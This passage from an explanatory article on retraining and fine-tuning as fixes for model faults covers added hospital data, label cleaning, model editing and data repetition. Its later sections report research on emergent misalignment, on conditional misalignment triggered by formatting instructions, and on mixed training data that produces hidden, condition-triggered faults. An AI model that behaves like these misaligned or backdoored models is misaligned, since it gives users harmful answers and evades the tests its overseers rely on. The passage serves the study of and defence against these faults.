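They also tried removing healthy X-rays from one collection until the disease was equally common in both. This was better than simply combining the collections in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but better than using one hospital's data alone in only 33. In the 61 cases where adding the second hospital's data had not done harm, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it discards data.

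The harm depended on the condition and on the measure. Adding a hospital's data nearly always improved detection of an enlarged heart but often worsened detection of pneumonia, which is harder to see. An earlier study of a single pair of hospitals found that combining their data raised average accuracy. That is compatible with these results, because an average can rise while a small group does worse. Compton and colleagues decided when to stop training using a score that ignored which hospital each patient came from. A stopping rule based on the worst-performing group might have reduced the harm.

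### Choosing which hospital to add

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) looked for a way to predict which hospitals' data would help. They used intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals to predict which patients would die, with 1,500 patient stays from each hospital for training. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

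To measure how similar two hospitals were, they trained a simple classifier to tell their records apart. The more confidently it could do so, the less similar the hospitals. They then tried several additions to the data from one hospital, number 199:

| Training data | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 only | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture from all the hospitals | 0.842 |
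| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

The three enlarged sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the differences between them. The length of training probably can't either, because these figures come from logistic regression, which has a single best fit to a given dataset. Once the model is close to that fit, further training normally changes little.

The differences are small, though, and each test set had only 400 patients, most of whom survived. Similarity was also a weak guide. When a model trained at one hospital was tested at another, the correlation between the similarity measure and the change in performance was only 0.30 in absolute value. With a small neural network, adding data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved results at hospital 443. Shen and colleagues also found that adding data from the three most similar hospitals,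 which had raised the AUC at hospital 199, lowered accuracy there for the worst-served group of patients from 75% to 50%, though they warn that this may reflect very small groups. At hospital 443, the same strategy raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 58% to 83%.

### Correcting what is already there

A team can also improve its data without adding any. In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) tested automatic cleaning on 14 datasets with seven kinds of model. They repeated each comparison on 20 random splits of the data and recorded an effect only if it was unlikely to be due to chance.

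| Fault in the data | Cleaning helped | No significant difference | Cleaning harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistent names | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 11% | 67% | 22% |

The comparison for missing values is between filling the gaps and deleting the incomplete records. Cleaning up duplicates did harm partly because the tools deleted records that were not duplicates.

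The other rows mix two experiments, one that cleans the training data and one that cleans the test data. When the fault was wrong labels, cleaning the test data raised the score in 75% of cases, since correct answers no longer counted as errors. Cleaning the training labels, with both models tested on the same cleaned data, helped in only 19% of cases, made no significant difference in 59% and harmed in 22%. If a team corrects its whole dataset and then reports a better score, most of the gain may therefore come from more accurate test labels rather than a better model.

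Automatic correction can do harm because the tool relies on a model trained on the suspect labels and sometimes changes correct labels. In most of these tests, Li and colleagues created the errors by flipping 5% of the labels in a class. Results were worst on the clothing dataset, the only one with real labelling errors, where cleaning harmed 9 of 14 results. Correcting that dataset by hand gave better models than correcting it automatically.

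A much larger study of hand correction had better results. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from the tobacco industry, which researchers use to train programs that sort documents into 16 types. Seven people worked on the review for about two years, and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Larson and Leach then retrained 13 models. The results for one of the most accurate, LayoutLMv3, show why the test labels matter:

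| Test | Trained on old labels | Trained on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old pages, old labels | 94.8% | Not tested |
| Old pages, corrected labels | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| 1,002 newer documents | 83.7% | 97.2% |

The model trained on the old labels had learned their errors. On test pages whose label had changed, it gave the old, wrong answer 76% of the time, and those answers counted as correct on the original test. Across all 13 models, retraining added 2.2 to 2.8 points on the corrected test pages. On the newer documents, models that read only the page image gained 10.0 to 15.7 points.

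More data can't explain this gain, because the training set shrank by about 7%. But Larson and Leach corrected labels and deleted pages at the same time. They removed every page they could not assign to a single type, and in the test set they removed three pages for each one they relabelled. If the training set was similar, much of the gain may have come from removing bad examples. Training a model with the relabelled pages removed too would show how much the new labels added. The same group also collected the newer documents, using its own definitions of the document types, so part of the gain may come from learning those definitions.

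The review may also explain some of the poor results in CleanML. An automatic error finder of the same kind caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels in the test set. Such tools look for labels that differ from a trained model's high-confidence predictions, so they miss errors common enough that the model has learned to predict them.

The benefit of cleaning training data also depends on how many errors it contains. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) measured the effects of cleaning the training data and the test data separately for programs that read handwriting. Retraining on cleaned data made almost no difference where fewer than 1% of the training samples were faulty, but it improved recognition on a dataset with more faults and more serious ones.

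### When each change helped or harmed

Each effect has now been positive in some experiments and negative in others. The first row of the table, for ordinary networks, uses the CIFAR-10 runs of different lengths described earlier.

| Change | Helped | Little or no effect | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training, same data | Ordinary network stopped early | Ordinary network already close to its best | Adversarial training past its best epoch; some forecasting models after a few epochs |
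| Added data | Records from similar hospitals; extra pictures in adversarial training, at the best epoch | Edited sentences, compared with as many ordinary ones | X-rays from hospitals where the disease is rarer, in many cases; records from dissimilar hospitals |
| Corrected labels | Hand correction and deletion, with a tenth of labels wrong | Under 1% of samples faulty; most automatic corrections | About a fifth of automatic corrections |

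None of these experiments tests all four combinations of data and training length, so they can't show how often the two effects cancel in practice. But they do make a disappointing fix harder to interpret. If retraining on added data leaves the error rate unchanged, the data may have been useless, or it may have helped while the extra epochs did harm. A control run on the old data can distinguish these cases if the team stops both runs by the same rule. Rice and colleagues' extra pictures, for example, look worthless only if the last epochs with them are compared to the best epoch without them.

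## Fine-tuning as the patch for language models

Developers seldom retrain a large language model from scratch to correct a fault, because that would take far more computation than the correction warrants. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, put the training text of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, at 18 trillion tokens. Ten passes over 1,000 corrective examples of 200 tokens each would total 2 million tokens, nine million times fewer. The usual patch is therefore fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on a small set of examples chosen for a purpose. Each example typically pairs a request with the answer the model should have given. Developers often freeze the original weights and train only a small number of extra ones, a technique called LoRA.

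The same cost rules out training a control model from scratch. Continuing to train on the old data may also be impossible, since a developer who adapts another company's model rarely has the text it was trained on. Developers can still run several other controls, each with the same starting weights, number of updates and learning-rate schedule as the fix.

| Control run | What it tests |
|---|---|
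| Equally many neutral examples, unrelated to the fault | Whether any further training would have removed the fault |
| The same requests with the old, faulty answers | Whether the corrected answers made the difference |
| Good examples from an unrelated subject | Whether the examples had to address the fault |
| Fewer corrective examples, with more passes | Whether the number of different examples mattered |
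| The fix again, in a different order | How much results vary by chance |

A run on neutral examples barely tests the effect of further training if the deployed model generated the answers. The model already predicts those answers well, so the updates largely cancel out.

None of these runs can show how the model would have turned out if its original training set had included the corrected examples. They also all start from the same weights, so the results may not hold for another model trained on the same text.

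### Fine-tuning against model editing

Model editing changes a few of a language model's weights to correct specific facts, for example so that it completes "The president of the United States is" with a new name. It aims to leave the model's other knowledge unchanged. Researchers measure how many of the new facts the model outputs when asked, how many it still outputs when they rephrase the question, and how well it does on general tests of knowledge, translation and arithmetic.

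Papers on model editing have long included fine-tuning as a weak baseline and blamed its poor results on overfitting and forgetting. Yang and colleagues read the published code and found that it trained the model on one fact until the model had memorised it, then moved on to the next and never went back. Ordinary fine-tuning makes repeated passes over all the facts. Yang and colleagues switched to ordinary passes, kept the batch size at one, and tested 1,000 facts from ZsRE, a standard dataset.

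| Model | Fine-tuning method | Facts learned, one at a time | Facts learned, ordinary passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | FT-M | 75.3% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | AdaLoRA | 3.8% | 90.5% |
| Mistral-7B | FT-M | 41.1% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | AdaLoRA | 2.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FT-M | 58.7% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdaLoRA | 3.4% | 90.6% |

FT-M trains chosen weights on the whole answer, and AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA. Two other methods barely improved and never learned more than 4.1% of the facts. One trained only on the last token of each answer, and the other let very few weights change.

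Yang and colleagues don't say whether the two schedules used the same number of updates, so the ordinary passes may have included more training. Another of their measurements makes this explanation unlikely. They divided the 1,000 facts into five groups and trained Llama on them one fact at a time. At the end, it retained 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. Too little training would have hurt all five groups about equally, whereas this pattern fits later facts overwriting earlier ones.

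The new schedule did not eliminate the side effects. Llama's average on the general tests was 57.3% before editing, 28.3% after FT-M with one fact at a time, and 39.3% after FT-M with ordinary passes. Larger batches reduced the damage. Yang and colleagues then searched for the best part of each network to train, and called the resulting method LocFT-BF. After 3,000 edits on ZsRE with this method, Llama had learned 99.0% of the facts, compared with 66.7% using the best specialised editor, and its general score was almost unchanged at 57.0%. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, models trained with LocFT-BF learned on average 33.7 percentage points more of the facts than with the best alternative.

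Some of that lead may come from tuning. The search covered 160 places in Llama and used three of the five general tests that later measured side effects. The researchers tuned only the batch size for the rival methods. The methods also suit different conditions. If corrections arrive one by one, LocFT-BF has to keep them all and retrain on the growing list, while an editor is meant to make each change once.

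The result also does not show that every kind of fine-tuning works well. When Yang and colleagues trained all the weights on the ZsRE facts, the models answered rephrased questions best, but the general score fell from 57.3% to 40.4% for Llama and from 44.8% to 16.1% for Mistral. Qwen's score did not fall.

Yang and colleagues did not include a run on neutral examples. This hardly matters for the share of facts learned, because the ZsRE answers are deliberately false and a model would not start giving them after extra training on something else. It matters more for the side effects. Without such a run, nobody can tell how much of the damage came from the new facts and how much from changing the weights at all.

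Earlier work had suggested that the baseline was unfair. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning with two small changes matched or beat specialised editors when making many edits together. Even so, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still fine-tunes on one fact at a time, with a new LoRA module for each, and reports that performance degrades rapidly over 6,000 edits. This test suits a system that must absorb each correction as it arrives, but not one that can wait and train on a batch. *KLOD* (2026) has a better-matched comparison. It uses LocFT-BF as a baseline and keeps the layer, batch size, learning rate, epoch count and set of facts the same, so only the training objective differs.

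Editing may still have an advantage on rephrased questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With side effects held about equal, editing carried new facts over to rephrased questions substantially better than fine-tuning did. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in fine-tuning on a dataset that puts irrelevant text before each question. Qwen had learned 99.7% of the facts but produced only 11.8% of them when the questions began with irrelevant text. Adding five versions of each training question, with random text in front, raised the figure to 44.9%. The added variety probably explains most of the gain, because the model had already memorised the original questions, but the experiment had no control with as many extra updates on those questions alone.

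### Repeating examples or finding new ones

A developer limited to a fixed number of updates has to choose between training on many examples and making many passes over fewer. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests this choice using worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. All the runs in the table below made 51,200 updates with a batch size of one, and each had its own complete learning-rate schedule. The scores are average accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

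| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

All three models scored more than twice as high after sixteen passes over 3,200 examples as after a single pass over 51,200. The repeated-data formula can't produce this result, because it never gives a repeated example more weight than a fresh one.

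Much of the gain came from learning to finish within the length limit. A model that is still reasoning at the limit gives no answer and scores nothing. For Olmo3-7B on GPQA, the one-pass model finished 244 of 792 attempts and got 105 right, while the sixteen-pass model finished 781 and got 317 right. Accuracy among finished attempts fell from 43.0% to 40.6%, but the one-pass model may have finished mainly the easier questions. If so, the sixteen-pass model did about as well on a harder mix. It also finished 537 more attempts and got 212 more right, a rate of 39%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

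A further experiment suggests the content of the solutions mattered less than their form. The researchers trained one copy of Olmo3-7B on solutions that ended in a wrong answer and another on the same number of solutions that ended in a right answer. After sixteen passes, the first scored 29.3% on GPQA and the second scored 23.4%. On the mathematics tests, the two were within three points of each other.

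All these results come from a single random seed, and each year of the competition has only 30 questions. The models had not previously been trained to follow instructions, so they had more to learn about finishing an answer than a deployed assistant would. The researchers chose the learning rate using the one-pass run, which should have favoured that run, so its poor result is more convincing.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* gives a similar result for a larger model and shows that new examples still help. Each run had 640 updates.

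| Examples | Passes | Batch size | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% |

The first two runs used the same number of updates and the same batch size, and the one with more repetition scored about 13 points higher on each test. The last two runs used different batch sizes, which let them match in both passes and updates despite having different numbers of examples. The run with eight times as many examples scored 3 to 4 points higher, but it also used eight times as much computation, so its larger batches may account for part of the gain.

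This makes it sensible for a developer planning a patch to try more training passes over the existing examples before paying for new ones.

### Undoing emergent misalignment

Researchers found in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly in general. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

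In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. They took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on correct examples. After 35 updates on four examples each, training on secure code had reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of updates.

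The model therefore didn't need to learn anything about secure code to stop giving harmful answers elsewhere. It presumably still had its earlier good behaviour, and almost any good examples could bring that back. The subject of the examples mattered more for the original habit of writing insecure code. After longer training, the model fine-tuned on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one fine-tuned on health advice. Unrelated examples seem to have suppressed the general misbehaviour while leaving more of the coding habit that caused it.

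Other evidence for a single shared cause comes from changing the network's internal signals directly, without retraining. The researchers separated these signals into many components and found one that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this component made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced such answers. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that other components had become weaker in the misaligned models, and that strengthening some of these restored good behaviour. Retraining on correct health advice may work by strengthening the same components.

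The reversal experiment had no run on neutral examples. Both sets contained good answers, so the comparison shows that the subject of the examples hardly mattered for the general misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that the answers had to be good. Perhaps 35 updates on any other data would also have removed the bad behaviour. OpenAI's other experiments are some evidence against this, because fine-tuning ordinary GPT-4o on harmless text written by people made it mildly incoherent and misaligned within 5 to 10 updates. However, that model started from a different state, so the result can't replace the missing control. The paper also cautions that light fine-tuning may not cure other kinds of misalignment.

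In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. When an added instruction told the model to format its answer as Python code, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Repeating the experiment with Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, gave consistent results. Ordinary examples therefore seem to be enough to pass the standard test, but neither dataset removed the fault completely. A rate of 0.41% is low, but a team that tested only the standard questions would have missed most of the remaining misalignment.

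At the other extreme in the amount of data, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety at One Shot* that a single safety example, repeated for a few epochs, fully restored safe behaviour in five models that fine-tuning had made unsafe. One example can hardly teach a model what is dangerous in general, so here too the model seems to have recovered something it had already learned. Repeating a single harmless example as often would test whether the example had to concern safety.

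Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code in otherwise identical runs. They saved copies during training, so they could compare different lengths of training as well as different data. Only two of the 12 models became clearly more misaligned on insecure code in both of two repeats. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned at least 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 updates and was not detectably more misaligned than the copy trained on secure code. By the end, its alignment score was 3.1 points lower in one repeat and 4.4 in the other, on a scale of 0 to 10.

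For that model, the harm seems to have needed both the bad examples and the longer training, so most of it was an interaction in the two-by-two comparison. That share is approximate because the early copies were not complete short runs. In five of the seven repeats where misalignment appeared, some earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the task without a detectable problem. A developer who has kept such a copy could remove the fault by going back to it, without adding data.

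### When clean examples strengthen a fault

In all these reversals, the good examples came after the bad ones. Mixing the two in one training set can instead introduce a fault. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean examples to a set of bad examples of the same kind, which had little or no effect alone, could produce a hidden fault, where the model behaved badly only under particular conditions and otherwise looked normal.

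They propose that the clean examples help the model learn when the bad behaviour applies by showing it cases of the same task where it doesn't. If every example of the task is bad, the model can't tell which circumstances go with the behaviour.

Clarke and colleagues ran controls that most studies of retraining lack. In their main experiment, training on the bad examples alone for as many updates as they used for the largest mixture had no effect, so the extra training wasn't the cause. In a small image classifier, adding the same number of correct examples from other categories made the fault slightly weaker instead of much stronger, so the larger dataset wasn't the cause either. General instruction data, the nearest thing to neutral examples for a language model, had no effect in two of the experiments and a weaker effect than closely matched clean data in a third.

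The equal-updates control covered only the largest mixture. The experiments used an image classifier and two small language models, and the researchers constructed the bad data themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident. Still, a developer who knows which examples are bad has a reason to remove them before retraining rather than rely on outnumbering them.

### Regressions between versions

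Fine-tuning and other updates can also cause regressions. *Beyond Learning* (2026) points out that correcting these regressions usually takes more training or task-specific data, which could cause new ones.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measures regressions in models that judge how well a document answers a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1 but got 5.7% of the older model's correct judgments wrong. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, this rate was only 2.3%. The rate also depended on the prompt. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, it was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another that used a detailed rubric.

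Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgments that Llama 3 had got right, while Llama 3 had got wrong 21.8% of those that Llama 3.1 got right. These figures imply that the update corrected nearly four judgments for each new error it introduced.

Comparing whole versions, as with OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, can't show whether added data caused a change. A language model can also answer the same question differently on two occasions, so the proper baseline for a break rate comes from running the old version twice and comparing its answers.

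Simple confidence measures predicted quite well which answers Arachne's repairs would break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for similar signals that an update would break a language model's answer, on tasks that included multiple-choice questions and mathematics, and found none that worked universally. For now, a team that depends on particular answers has to run both versions on the same questions and compare the results.
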